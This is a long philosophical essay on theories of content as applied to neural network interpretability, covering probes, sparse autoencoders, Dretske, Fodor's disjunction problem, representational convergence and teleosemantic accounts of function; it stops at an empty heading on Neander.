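# Whether functions and selection histories can fix what the internal states of neural networks represent

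## What it means for a state inside a network to represent something

A representation is a state or object that stands for something else. A map represents a territory, the word "horse" represents horses, and on most accounts of the mind a pattern of activity in someone's brain can represent a horse too. Researchers who study artificial neural networks likewise report that a unit or a direction inside a language model represents the Golden Gate Bridge, or the truth of a sentence. People settle by convention what maps and words stand for, but nobody did this for the internal states of a trained network. Engineers choose how the network learns and have to find out afterwards what it has learned. We can therefore ask what makes a claim about what these states represent true, as philosophers had already asked about brains. An answer to that question is a *theory of content*.

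### Networks and the tools for reading them

A neural network transforms a list of numbers in stages called layers, each made up of simple units ("neurons"). A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant offset, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer that receives $x$ therefore outputs $h = \phi(Wx + b)$, where $W$ holds the weights, $b$ holds the offsets and $\phi$ is the fixed function. The list $h$ is the layer's *activation vector* for that input. If the layer has $d$ units, $h$ is a point in a $d$-dimensional *activation space*. A direction $v$ in that space is a fixed weighting of the units, and $v \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along it. That number can closely track a property of the input even when no single unit does.

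The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them. A *loss function* $L$ measures how badly the network did on an example. *Gradient descent* calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This repeats over millions or billions of examples, and no part of the rule specifies what any unit should represent.

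Language models learn by predicting text. The network receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is high when the token that came next had a low probability. Developers then train the model further, on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, to turn it into a usable chatbot (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

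The simplest tool for looking inside is the *probe*, a small classifier trained on labeled activation vectors. A researcher might collect sentences with singular and plural subjects, record the activation vector $h$ at one layer for each, and fit a vector $w$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h)$ is near 1 for the plurals and near 0 for the singulars ($\sigma$ maps any number into that range). The result is a direction, $w$, and a score for how well it sorts sentences not used in the fitting. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a long catalogue of information that activations contain. They add that the field still has to be careful about what it concludes from the mere presence of information.

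A probe can find only properties that someone has chosen to look for, whereas *sparse autoencoders* work without labels. They are motivated by the hypothesis that networks pack more properties into a layer than it has units, which would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second, small network. Its encoder takes in $h$ and computes a much longer list, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its decoder then approximately reconstructs $h$ as $\hat{h} = W_{dec}f$. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and activity in $f$, so that only a few entries are active for any one input. The result is a large dictionary of directions, the columns of $W_{dec}$, and a short list of the directions active for each input.

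The dictionary's entries come without names, so people or automated systems label them afterwards, typically by looking at the inputs that make an entry active. With *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for controlling language models, a user can search such labels for a concept and extract the matching direction. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, and a different size may divide the same activations more finely or more coarsely.

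Probes and autoencoders analyze a network's activations without changing them. In an *intervention*, an experimenter deliberately changes an activation in a running network and observes the effects downstream. Ablation deletes all or part of an activation, patching replaces it with the value the network computed for a different input, and steering adds a multiple of some direction. Lasri and colleagues (2022, cited in Millière and Buckner) erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, presents the entries of a sparse autoencoder as candidates that still need this kind of causal check, and limits the conclusions of any such check to the range of inputs tested.

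### Vehicles, contents and two senses of "representation"

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" in two senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that it sometimes refers to a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Williams's earlier essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024) documents individual papers switching between the two. For example, Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network, but also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of dogs.

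Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing. The content is what it represents, which may be an object, a property, or a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. It is simplest to use "feature" only for the vehicle, as found by some interpretability method, and to call the property it supposedly stands for its content. Researchers can then ask separately what a model represents (dogs, or just fluffy things?) and which parts of the model represent it (single neurons, or directions across many?).

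The philosopher Frances Egan illustrates the distinction with an adding machine. A first mapping groups the machine's physical states into symbols, such as the numerals "2" and "3". A second mapping interprets the symbols as numbers. The machine adds if the states for 2 and 3 cause it to enter the state for 5, and likewise for other pairs. Only the physical states, not the numbers, are causes in this process. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan makes the general point that a representation takes part in a causal process by virtue of its vehicle. The same holds for networks. An experimenter can delete a direction but cannot delete its content alone, so every intervention is directly an experiment on vehicles.

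"Representation" has a thin sense and a thick one. In the thin, engineering sense, any intermediate activation pattern is a representation of the input, so "representation learning" fairly describes most of what deep networks do. In the thick sense, a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry content about something else and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. Williams and colleagues suspect that engineers picked the word because they already assumed the thick sense.

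The thin sense is harmless until someone draws a thick conclusion from it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, find this in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' (2024) proposal that models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. To compare two networks, researchers compute how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs in a set, then measure how well the two tables of similarities agree. Larger and better models agree more, even when one processes images and the other text. But two networks can arrange the same inputs in the same way, and this doesn't establish what a given state in either of them stands for. Landau and Keren also report a follow-up by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who corrected for the chance matches that become more common as models grow. Many of the alignment effects then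 disappeared, and those that remained were more modest and local.

### Information, usable information and used information

Notions of representation can also fall between the thin sense and the thick one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the notions used in their fields into three levels.

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it statistically depends on non-accidentally. Every hidden layer then represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This broad definition lets someone compare how well two encodings keep what a task needs and discard the rest, without first arguing about whether either is really a representation. But Level 1 can't account for error. Baker and colleagues describe a person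 wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. Her visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so they don't count as errors at Level 1. Level 1 also doesn't pick out a single content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and an element of surface texture, so at this level it represents all three. When the label on a sparse-autoencoder feature rests only on the inputs that activate the feature, it is Level 1 evidence.

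A state meets Level 2 if it carries information that bears on the system's goals, in a format that some later stage could read. Signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but it is so entangled that only a complicated decoder could extract it. Later visual areas reformat it so that a linear decoder can extract it. Processing can never add information about the input, but it can add *usable* information, which Level 1 does not capture. Making information usable is a large part of what layers are for. The standard test for Level 2 is a linear probe.

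At Level 2, a state can misrepresent something relative to a task. Baker and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that an electrical outlet produces the same activity in the brain's face area as a real face. By Level 1 standards, the area represents faces-or-outlets, so both responses are correct. If the task is to identify other people, the response to the outlet is a misrepresentation. However, the researcher chooses both the task and the decoder, and Level 2 offers no way to settle a dispute between researchers who choose differently. The system itself may also never read the information.

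Level 3 therefore counts a state only if the system uses it, meaning that the state affects later processing or behaviour. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, several brain areas may carry information about direction, but area MT stands out because interfering with it changes the monkey's judgement. Such experiments are crude in brains, where stimulation tends to affect whole regions, but in artificial networks the experimenter can change any activation. This is why so much of the recent evidence about representation in language models comes from interventions. Misrepresentation at this level explains actual mistakes. For example, when a hand tries to grasp an object that isn't there, the state that misrepresents is the one whose effects would have been appropriate if an object had been within reach.

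Even so, showing that a state has effects does not show what it represents. Researchers have known for decades that cells in a frog's optic tectum respond to small dark moving spots and trigger the snap at prey, but they still disagree about whether the cells' content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes states that have no effect yet but will acquire one, like a foreign phrase someone memorises by sound before learning the language.

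Baker and colleagues decline to rank the levels because they think each serves its own kind of research. That seems right for their purposes. But someone who says that a direction represents truth, and means this to explain the model's later behavior, is making a Level 3 claim, which a good probe score does not support. The levels also seem to describe a real gap between what researchers believe and what they can show. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some visitors to the team's poster said they thought about representation at one level and published at a lower one, and none reported the reverse.

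### Conditions on a theory of content

The frog case raises two questions: what makes a state a representation at all, and what makes it represent one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls these the representational status question and the content-determination question. The three levels bear mostly on the first. Philosophers have come to expect certain things of any theory that answers the second, and Egan's list of them is fairly typical.

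A theory of representation has to allow for error. Smoke means fire in the sense that where there is smoke there must be fire. This kind of meaning cannot be false, because if nothing is burning, the smoke never meant fire. Beliefs and sentences, however, can be false. If the states of a network represent in the thick sense, it must be possible for one of them to occur and be wrong. Much of the appeal of teleosemantics, the family of theories that tie content to function, comes from its promise to explain error, since a thing can have a function and fail to perform it.

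The theory also has to select one content from the candidates. Egan treats this as inseparable from the requirement that the theory allow for error, since a state can't be definitely inaccurate unless it has a definite condition for being accurate. For example, a feature might fire for horses and for some cows seen at night. Whether firing for those cows is a mistake depends on whether the feature's content is "horse" or something wider, and the difficulty of saying which is known as the disjunction problem.

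A theory of content must also explain content without appealing to meaning, reference, understanding or any related notion. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that if aboutness is real, it must really be something else. A percent sign or a stop sign gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts, but those thoughts cannot all get their meaning in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, no causal theory is generally agreed to meet this restriction while also separating the causes that fix content from those that do not.

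The restriction is easy to break without noticing when the subject is a neural network. A probe for plural subjects needs labels from someone who knows what a plural is, and the name of a sparse-autoencoder feature comes from a reader's description. Both can be evidence of what a state represents, but they can't be what makes the state represent it, because its content would then derive from the labeller's understanding.

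The last condition is that content should help to explain behaviour. William Ramsey, whose criteria Egan reviews, requires content to be causally relevant to what a representation does. The adding machine shows why this is hard to satisfy, because the vehicles do all the causing. A common reply is that content explains something the causal story leaves out. A list of activations explains why a model produces "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". Saying that one of those activations represents a plural subject also explains why "are" was the right word, and what had gone wrong when the model produced "is". Egan thinks that the mathematical description of a mechanism, together with the facts about its environment, already explains its successes and failures, and that content is a gloss theorists add for their own purposes rather than part of the explanation itself.

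## Why correlation does not settle what a state represents

The habit of naming a feature after the inputs that activate it can be turned into a theory of content, on which a state represents whatever it correlates with most closely. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed an influential theory of this kind in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, and its problems shaped much of the later debate.

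### Mutual information and the horse feature

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $F$ record whether a feature fires and $Y$ record whether some label applies to the input. Then

$$I(F;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid F),$$

where $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(Y \mid F)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know whether the feature fired. If the two variables are independent, the result is zero. The simplest informational theory of content gives each feature the label with which it shares the most information.

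Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images show horses, 20 others show cows at night, and a feature fires on exactly those 120. Before we look at the feature, our uncertainty about whether an image shows a horse is 0.469 bits. If the feature does not fire, the image shows no horse. If it fires, which happens for 12% of the images, the image shows a horse five times in six, and 0.650 bits of uncertainty remain. The feature therefore carries $0.469 - 0.12 \times 0.650 \approx 0.39$ bits of information about whether an image shows a horse. It carries 0.53 bits about whether an image shows a horse or a cow at night, which is all the uncertainty about that label.

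| Label | Chance that it applies when the feature fires | Information shared with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.83 | 0.39 bits |
| Cow at night | 0.17 | 0.06 bits |
| Horse or cow at night | 1 | 0.53 bits |
| Neither | 0 | 0.53 bits |

The theory assigns the feature the content "horse or cow at night", and with that content the feature never makes a mistake. Changing the numbers would not fix this, because no label can share more information with a feature than the feature's own entropy, and the label "whatever makes this feature fire" always reaches that limit. As the bottom row shows, a label and its negation also always share the same amount of information with a feature, so the measure can't distinguish a state that represents horses from one that represents their absence.

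Dretske did not define content by mutual information. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, explained, the mathematical theory of communication deals in averages, and nobody can average the news that a grandmother has had a stroke with the news that a daughter is getting married. Content belongs to the individual signal. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if

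$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1, \quad \text{while} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows. The dependence must also be lawful and not a coincidence. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there has to be some.

By this definition, the firing of the horse feature does not carry the information that there is a horse, since the probability of a horse given the firing is only 0.83. It does carry the information that there is either a horse or a cow at night, and whatever follows from that, such as that there is an animal. Dretske's 1981 theory identified a cognitive state's content with the most specific information it carries, which among these candidates is again the disjunction.

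In *Probability and information*, Suppes objected to Dretske's demand for a probability of 1, though he did not think the mistake fatal to Dretske's plan. With a threshold of 0.8, the firing would carry "horse" and could be wrong. But it would also carry "horse or cow at night", and something else would have to determine which of the two it represented. Dretske demanded a probability of 1 because, with a lower threshold, a signal could carry each of two pieces of information without carrying both together, and information could be lost along a chain even though each link passed it on.

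### The disjunction problem

Information in Dretske's sense, like smoke as a sign of fire, cannot be false, so a theory that builds content out of it needs a separate account of error. In 1984 Jerry Fodor argued that this is hard for any theory that ties content to causes. Applied to the horse feature, the argument runs as follows:

1. A state represents the kind of thing that reliably causes it.
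2. Horses reliably cause this feature to fire.
3. Cows at night also reliably cause it to fire.
4. So the kind of thing that reliably causes it is "horse or cow at night", and this is what it represents.
5. A cow at night is a horse or a cow at night.
6. So the feature is correct when it fires for a cow at night.

The same argument applies to any other supposed mistake, because whatever caused the mistake also counts as something the state represents. So no state ever misrepresents anything. Anyone who thinks states can be wrong has to reject or restrict the first premise.

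In *Covariance II*, the philosopher Robert Cummins argues that any cause becomes reliable once we describe the circumstances in enough detail. If so, we cannot dismiss the cows as an unreliable cause. Some mistakes are also systematic, as when a person always takes shrews for mice.

A more natural move is to count only what causes the state in normal conditions, such as daylight. Dretske allowed something similar when he calculated probabilities against a background that we treat as fixed. For example, we ignore the possibility that a gauge's spring might break when we ask what the gauge indicates. He admitted that deciding what to ignore is partly pragmatic. In our example, leaving out the 20 cows at night only makes "horse" and "horse or cow at night" tie, since both now apply to the same 100 of the remaining 980 images and each shares 0.48 bits with the feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia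 of Philosophy, following Fodor, adds that even if a state means "horse" in good light, we still need a reason why it keeps that meaning in the dark. We also can't justify choosing daylight by saying that the feature gets horses right then, since this assumes the content we wanted to explain.

Dretske explained error mainly by appealing to learning. During learning, a state comes to carry a certain kind of information, and the system comes to rely on it. If the state later occurs without that information, the system has a false belief. Fodor replied that if a learner trained on horses had met a cow at night during training, the cow would have triggered the state too, so we could equally say that the learner acquired the content "horse or cow at night". A teacher who meant the learner to pick out horses would settle which content was acquired, but only through intentions that already have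 content. Cummins adds that organisms seem to learn without ever becoming perfect indicators, in which case the learning period that Dretske needs may never occur. The same worry applies to networks, which commonly still make some errors when training ends.

### Nearer causes, the direction of representation and Santa Claus

Correlation would leave content open even if nothing ever went wrong. A horse reflects light, the light reaches a camera's sensor, the sensor produces pixel values, and the early layers of the network transform them. The feature depends on every link in this chain. If the horse affects the feature only through the pixels, then

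$$I(F;\text{pixels}) \geq I(F;\text{horse}),$$

so the most informative label will tend to lie close to the network and far from the horse. In fact the pixels determine whether the feature fires, so it shares its full 0.53 bits with them. Dretske's definition doesn't single out the more distant link either. On his account, a sound that carries the information that the doorbell is ringing also carries the information that someone is pressing the button.

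Mutual information is also symmetric ($I(F;Y) = I(Y;F)$), but representation is not, since a thought can represent a horse without the horse representing the thought. Early causal theorists made the same complaint against theories based on resemblance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Judy that resembles both her and her identical twin, Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because she played the right causal role in producing it. Requiring a state to be an effect of what it represents accounts for the asymmetry, but it does not help with the disjunction problem, because the cow also causes the state.

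Santa Claus is a harder case, since he never causes anything. The label "Santa Claus is present" is false of every scene, so its entropy is zero and no state can have mutual information with it. Some causal theorists reply that a law can connect a property to a thought even if nothing has the property, as with being a unicorn. This reply fails for supposed individuals such as Vulcan, a planet that astronomers wrongly postulated, because laws relate properties, not individuals. Another option is to build the content "unicorn" from parts that have real instances, such as a horse, a horn and the relation between them.

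### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution keeps the causes but ranks them. Cows at night trigger the horse feature, he would say, only because horses do. On this theory, a state means "horse" under three conditions:

- It is a law that horses cause the state.
- If anything else causes the state, its doing so depends on the fact that horses do, and not the other way round.
- The dependence holds at a single time, whatever order the connections arose in.

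The last condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dog. The dog salivates at a bell only because it first salivated at food, but its salivation does not mean "food".

This theory seems to give the right answer. If horses stopped triggering the feature, cows at night would stop triggering it too. But the network could learn to tell cows at night from horses, and horses would still trigger the feature. The connection with horses is therefore the basic one, and firing for cows is a mistake. This explanation doesn't rely on purposes or history.

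The main difficulty is that the two counterfactuals rely on different ways of breaking a connection. Cummins makes this point about mice and shrews, and it also applies to horses and cows. Suppose that horses and cows at night both trigger the feature through a horse-like silhouette that an earlier layer detects. If we cut the link between the silhouette and the feature, neither animal triggers the feature. If we cut the link between either animal and the silhouette, the other animal still triggers it. So the asymmetry appears only if we break the horse connection after the silhouette and the cow connection before it. That choice looks natural to someone who already takes the feature to be about horses. Cummins concedes that Fodor could write the choice into the definition, but he doubts that the result would still explain why the state means "horse".

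Cummins also imagines a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice are rare, so the children learn to catch them by practising on shrews, and one child, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse. The state she has learned to use seems to be about mice, and she is mistaken when a shrew triggers it. Yet mice would trigger it only because shrews did in her training. Fodor can answer that only her present dispositions matter, but the example suggests that the state is about mice because the purpose of the training was to catch mice.

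The encyclopedia reports an objection by Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa that an electrode can trigger a brain state whether or not dogs can trigger it. Likewise, in an artificial network, an experimenter can turn on the horse feature by steering, whether or not horses activate it. Read strictly, Fodor's second condition then fails for any feature that someone can switch on directly.

### Wentworth and Petersen on interpretability

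The alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen brought this problem to interpretability in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an April 2025 dialogue. They argue that most work in the field has it too. Suppose that an image generator contains a vector for horses but sometimes activates it by mistake, so that when given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the generator cleans it up as though it showed a horse. A researcher looking for a vector that is active if and only if horses are present will reject this one or conclude that it represents several things. Correlations alone can't distinguish a vector that represents several things from one that represents only horses and is sometimes activated by mistake.

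Petersen's remedy is to ask what selection shaped the vector to do, though Wentworth is not sure this is the right approach. They describe the field as mostly correlational, which fits how researchers name features better than how they test them, since researchers now often intervene on a feature after naming it. Several replies to the dialogue try to avoid appealing to selection.

One commenter proposed that a state is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. Suppose an observer sees a cow at night, and someone then shines a torch on it. If the observer thought brown fur and black-and-white spots were equally likely, "horse or cow at night" describes the state accurately. If the observer confidently expected a horse, the observer was wrong, and we can say so without mentioning purposes. This is the strongest of the replies because it considers how the system uses the state. For example,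 if an image generator paints a mane on the cow, we have evidence about its state that correlation alone could not provide.

But an accurate prediction can have false content. Petersen points out in the dialogue that a language model may be predicting its text very well when it produces "the earth is flat." It is also unclear whether appealing to prediction avoids appealing to purposes. A network's output is a list of numbers, and one natural explanation of why it counts as a prediction *of the next token* is that training scored it against the next token.

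Another commenter defended correlation by saying that features respond to approximations of their objects. On this view, the horse feature fires for any image close enough to images of horses, including an image of a cow at night. Distance is symmetric, though, so we need a reason to treat horses as the object and the cow as the approximation. Frequency gives one here, since there are five times as many horses, but the same standard would make a smoke alarm a toast detector if it reacted mostly to burnt toast.

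The commenter extended the idea to Santa Claus. Children learn to infer facts about the world from what adults say, and adults say similar things whether Santa exists or they are all pretending. A child who can't tell the two patterns apart may settle on the simpler explanation. On this account, errors can build up from one learned encoding to the next until a feature doesn't correspond even approximately to anything real, and we can no longer use correlation to determine what it approximates.

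Another reply is that the researcher's list of labels was incomplete. It included real horses and cows but left out "looks like a horse", and with that label the correlation would have been perfect. This may be the right answer for many visual features, but it implies that the feature never errs and that it represents an appearance rather than an animal. If we say the same about every state, nothing in the network represents horses, and no state was wrong when the network painted the mane. Some odd responses may also come from the autoencoder rather than the network, as another commenter noted.

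### Alignment between networks

Comparisons between whole networks leave the same question open. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) based their claim of convergence on the similarities that a network $f$ assigns to pairs of inputs, $K(i,j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$. They compared two networks by counting how many of each input's nearest neighbours the networks shared. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks were more alike. When they compared language models with vision models on captions and images, the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with a lot left to explain.

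Their argument that the shared structure belongs to *reality* rests on an idealised world. Events $z$ produce images $x$ and texts $y$, and each event corresponds to exactly one image and one text. Some networks learn by telling observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. In the ideal case, the similarity such a network assigns to two observations equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

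$$K_{\text{PMI}}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}.$$

One-to-one correspondences preserve probabilities, so

$$K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a,x_b) = K_{\text{PMI}}(z_a,z_b) = K_{\text{PMI}}(y_a,y_b).$$

This explains why the networks would align, but it does not make their states represent the events. The learned similarities fit the statistics of the images, the texts and the events equally well, so the problem of the causal chain recurs. In a footnote, Huh and colleagues even allow that an "event" could be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning.

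Landau and Keren conclude that this kind of evidence cannot resolve the disjunction problem, because it doesn't separate correct representation from error. For example, if two networks both mistake cows at night for horses, that shared error increases the agreement between them.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced the chance matches in such scores to the width and depth of larger networks. Even unrelated activations show some covariance, and the total grows with the width of the layers. For two independent sets of standardised activations with $d_x$ and $d_y$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, the expected sum of squared covariances is $d_x d_y/(n-1)$. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match, so a high score is more likely to arise by chance. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly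 shuffled which caption went with which image, recalculated the score each time, and rescaled the real score so that anything within the range of chance counted as zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, the correlation between the alignment score and the language model's ability was 0.86 for linear centered kernel alignment, which compares the whole table of similarities, and 0.89 for Procrustes distance, which compares the overall shapes of the two sets of activations. Afterwards, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.39. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So better models are increasingly similar in which inputs they place near each other, but there is little evidence that they are similar in how far apart they place the inputs. Gröger and colleagues regard this as refining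 the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it.

Landau and Keren take the result as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, but the connection is looser than that. Shuffling removes coincidences, whereas the disjunction problem concerns real correlations and would remain even if two networks matched exactly.

Later work is mixed. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that networks that learn to predict the same environment converge, within limits that depend on their architecture. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange standards of alignment in a lattice, with the Platonic claim at the top and neighbour overlap, the main evidence for it, near the bottom. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that randomly initialised language models were more similar to one another than trained ones were,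 a similarity the random models could not have learned from the world.

### Variables that correlational analyses miss

Such analyses can also overlook something that a network computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a small network learned to classify two properties of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new examples and read both from the same layer in the same way. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5%. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one.

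Comparisons between networks were also misleading. A network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another experiment, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks that had been trained on easier tasks with the same inputs and could not do the hard tasks at all. The bias arises partly because networks learn easy properties first, and partly because they can compute a nonlinear property in several ways, which can produce patterns that no linear map converts into one another. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some of the similarity between models may therefore come from converging on the easiest properties, though they also consider the more optimistic view that learning systems face real common constraints.

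Interventions can confirm that a property found in a network matters to its behaviour, but researchers usually rely on correlational analyses to choose where to intervene. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, to illustrate how much these analyses could miss. Every intermediate state contributes to the computation, but the encryption prevents a simple decoder from reading what the state encodes.

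## Functions that come from selection

Broomhilda's training on shrews had a purpose only because her elders already had thoughts about mice. Teleosemantics needs purposes that do not depend on anyone's thoughts, and its defenders find them in biology, where hearts are for pumping blood even though nobody designed them. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* dates the programme to the mid-1980s, when the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published its founding works.

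### What a heart is for

Healthy hearts both pump blood and make a thumping sound, so we have to look at their history to tell which effect they are for. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring because of the pumping, and that is why their descendants have hearts. The thumping was a by-product. The *selected function* of a part is the effect that explains why selection kept parts of that kind. Karen Neander defended this account of biological functions in *Functions as Selected Effects*. Because parts can lose their functions, some versions of the account count only recent selection. For example, a penguin's flippers descend from wings that selection kept for flight, but flying is no longer their function.

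On Cummins's rival account, a part's function is the role it plays in some capacity of a larger system. *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out that, by that standard, generating pressure waves is also a function of the heart. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, adds that clouds would have the function of making rain, given their role in the water cycle. Her main complaint is that Cummins's account requires a part to be able to perform its function. But a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, just as a broken can opener is still for opening cans.

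Selection therefore provides a standard that a part can fail to meet. This standard is a fact about history and implies nothing about what ought to happen. Some philosophers object that William Harvey discovered the heart's function without knowing about natural selection, so "function" can't mean something about selection. Millikan replies that she is not describing what people have in mind when they use the word. She compares her definition to the statement that water is H₂O, which is true of water even if the people who talk about it don't know that.

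Her definition covers more than genes and organs. Roughly, an item can acquire a function in two ways. It can be a copy of earlier items and exist because those items performed the function. Or it can be produced by a device that has the function and normally performs it by making such items. The second way allows new items to have functions. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses the example of a chameleon that turns a shade of brown its colouring mechanism may never have produced before. The shade still has the function of matching the branch, because selection kept the mechanism for matching whatever background the chameleon is on. Similarly, a language model that processes a new sentence computes activation vectors it has never computed before. If those vectors have functions, they get them from the mechanism that produces them.

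Most defenders of teleosemantics also accept that learning can create functions. Whether gradient descent does so is a separate question, but we can assume for now that it does.

### The argument from function to misrepresentation

The core of teleosemantics is an argument that functions can explain how a state comes to have a content, and how it can be wrong:

1. A mechanism has the function of doing whatever explains why selection kept mechanisms of its kind.
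2. Selection kept some mechanisms because they produced or used internal states that matched certain conditions in the world.
3. Such a state represents the condition it has to match if the mechanism is to perform its function in the way that got it selected.
4. The state can occur when that condition does not hold, since selection only requires the match to have held often enough in the past.
5. So the state can misrepresent.

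None of the premises mentions meaning or understanding, except for the word "represents" in the third, which the theory is meant to explain. If the argument works, it also deals with the disjunction problem. In the earlier example, an image generator paints a mane on a noisy picture of a cow at night. If training scored each output by how closely it resembled the original picture, painting a mane lowered the loss when the picture showed a horse and raised it when the picture showed a cow. Both animals made the feature fire, but only the horses help to explain why training kept the link between the feature and the mane. That is a reason to say that the feature represents horses and misrepresents the cow, and it does not depend on how often either animal appears.

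Theories diverge at the third premise, over whether the relevant mechanism is the *producer*, which generates the state, or the *consumer*, which acts on it.

### Millikan and Papineau on consumers

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear them run into trees, look up or look down, respectively. Papineau argues that these responses determine what the calls represent. Papineau's general rule is that if a consumer of a representation $R$ responds to it with behaviour $B$, and has the function of achieving an end $E$, then $R$ represents the condition $C$ that ensures $B$ will achieve $E$. For the eagle call, $B$ is looking up and $E$ is survival. Looking up helps a monkey survive if there is an eagle about, so the call means "eagle".

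A monkey's eagle call would mean "eagle" even if clouds and low-flying aeroplanes caused most of the calls. To see why selection might produce a monkey that calls so readily, suppose that looking up does a monkey 1 unit of harm and failing to notice an eagle does 1,000. Calling is then worthwhile whenever the probability of an eagle is above 1 in 1,000, so nearly all the calls could be false alarms. Labelling the call by its usual causes would give the wrong meaning, "cloud", because looking up at clouds is wasted effort and contributed nothing to the survival of the signalling system. Papineau makes a comparison with sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg although nearly all of them die without doing so.

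Millikan's theory is similar, but she starts from whole systems of signals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the producer and consumer of the signals must be designed to cooperate, by natural selection or by learning. The signals' content then depends on which correspondence with the world explains why the consumer's past behaviour helped it to survive or spread. For example, the direction and length of one part of a honeybee's dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. Other bees find food by flying accordingly, so a dance represents nectar at a particular place, even if no bee has danced about that place before. A rule of this kind could also cover a network feature whose strength matters, with each level of activation representing, say, a different distance.

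Other conditions also had to hold. Bees need oxygen and gravity to reach the nectar, but their dances aren't about either. Some interpreters of Millikan therefore count only conditions specific to the signal, excluding any that are equally present without it.

This theory may apply even to a network's middle layers, which only pass numbers to other layers, because Papineau allows a consumer to have an end much more specific than survival. The heart, lungs and blood vessels all help to circulate oxygen, but the heart's own contribution is pumping, and it has still done its job if the lungs fail. Similarly, one part of the visual system may have the job of constructing representations of objects from an edge detector's outputs. Those outputs represent edges because that part uses them in ways appropriate to edges.

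A researcher who accepts a consumer theory should therefore find out which later components the feature affects and what they do when it is active. The researcher should then find the training examples on which this lowered the loss, and what distinguishes them from the examples on which it did not. In the image generator, the later component is whatever produces the mane, and the examples are pictures of horses. A list of the inputs that activate the feature most strongly would not show which components use the feature or when that use lowered the loss.

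### Neander on producers

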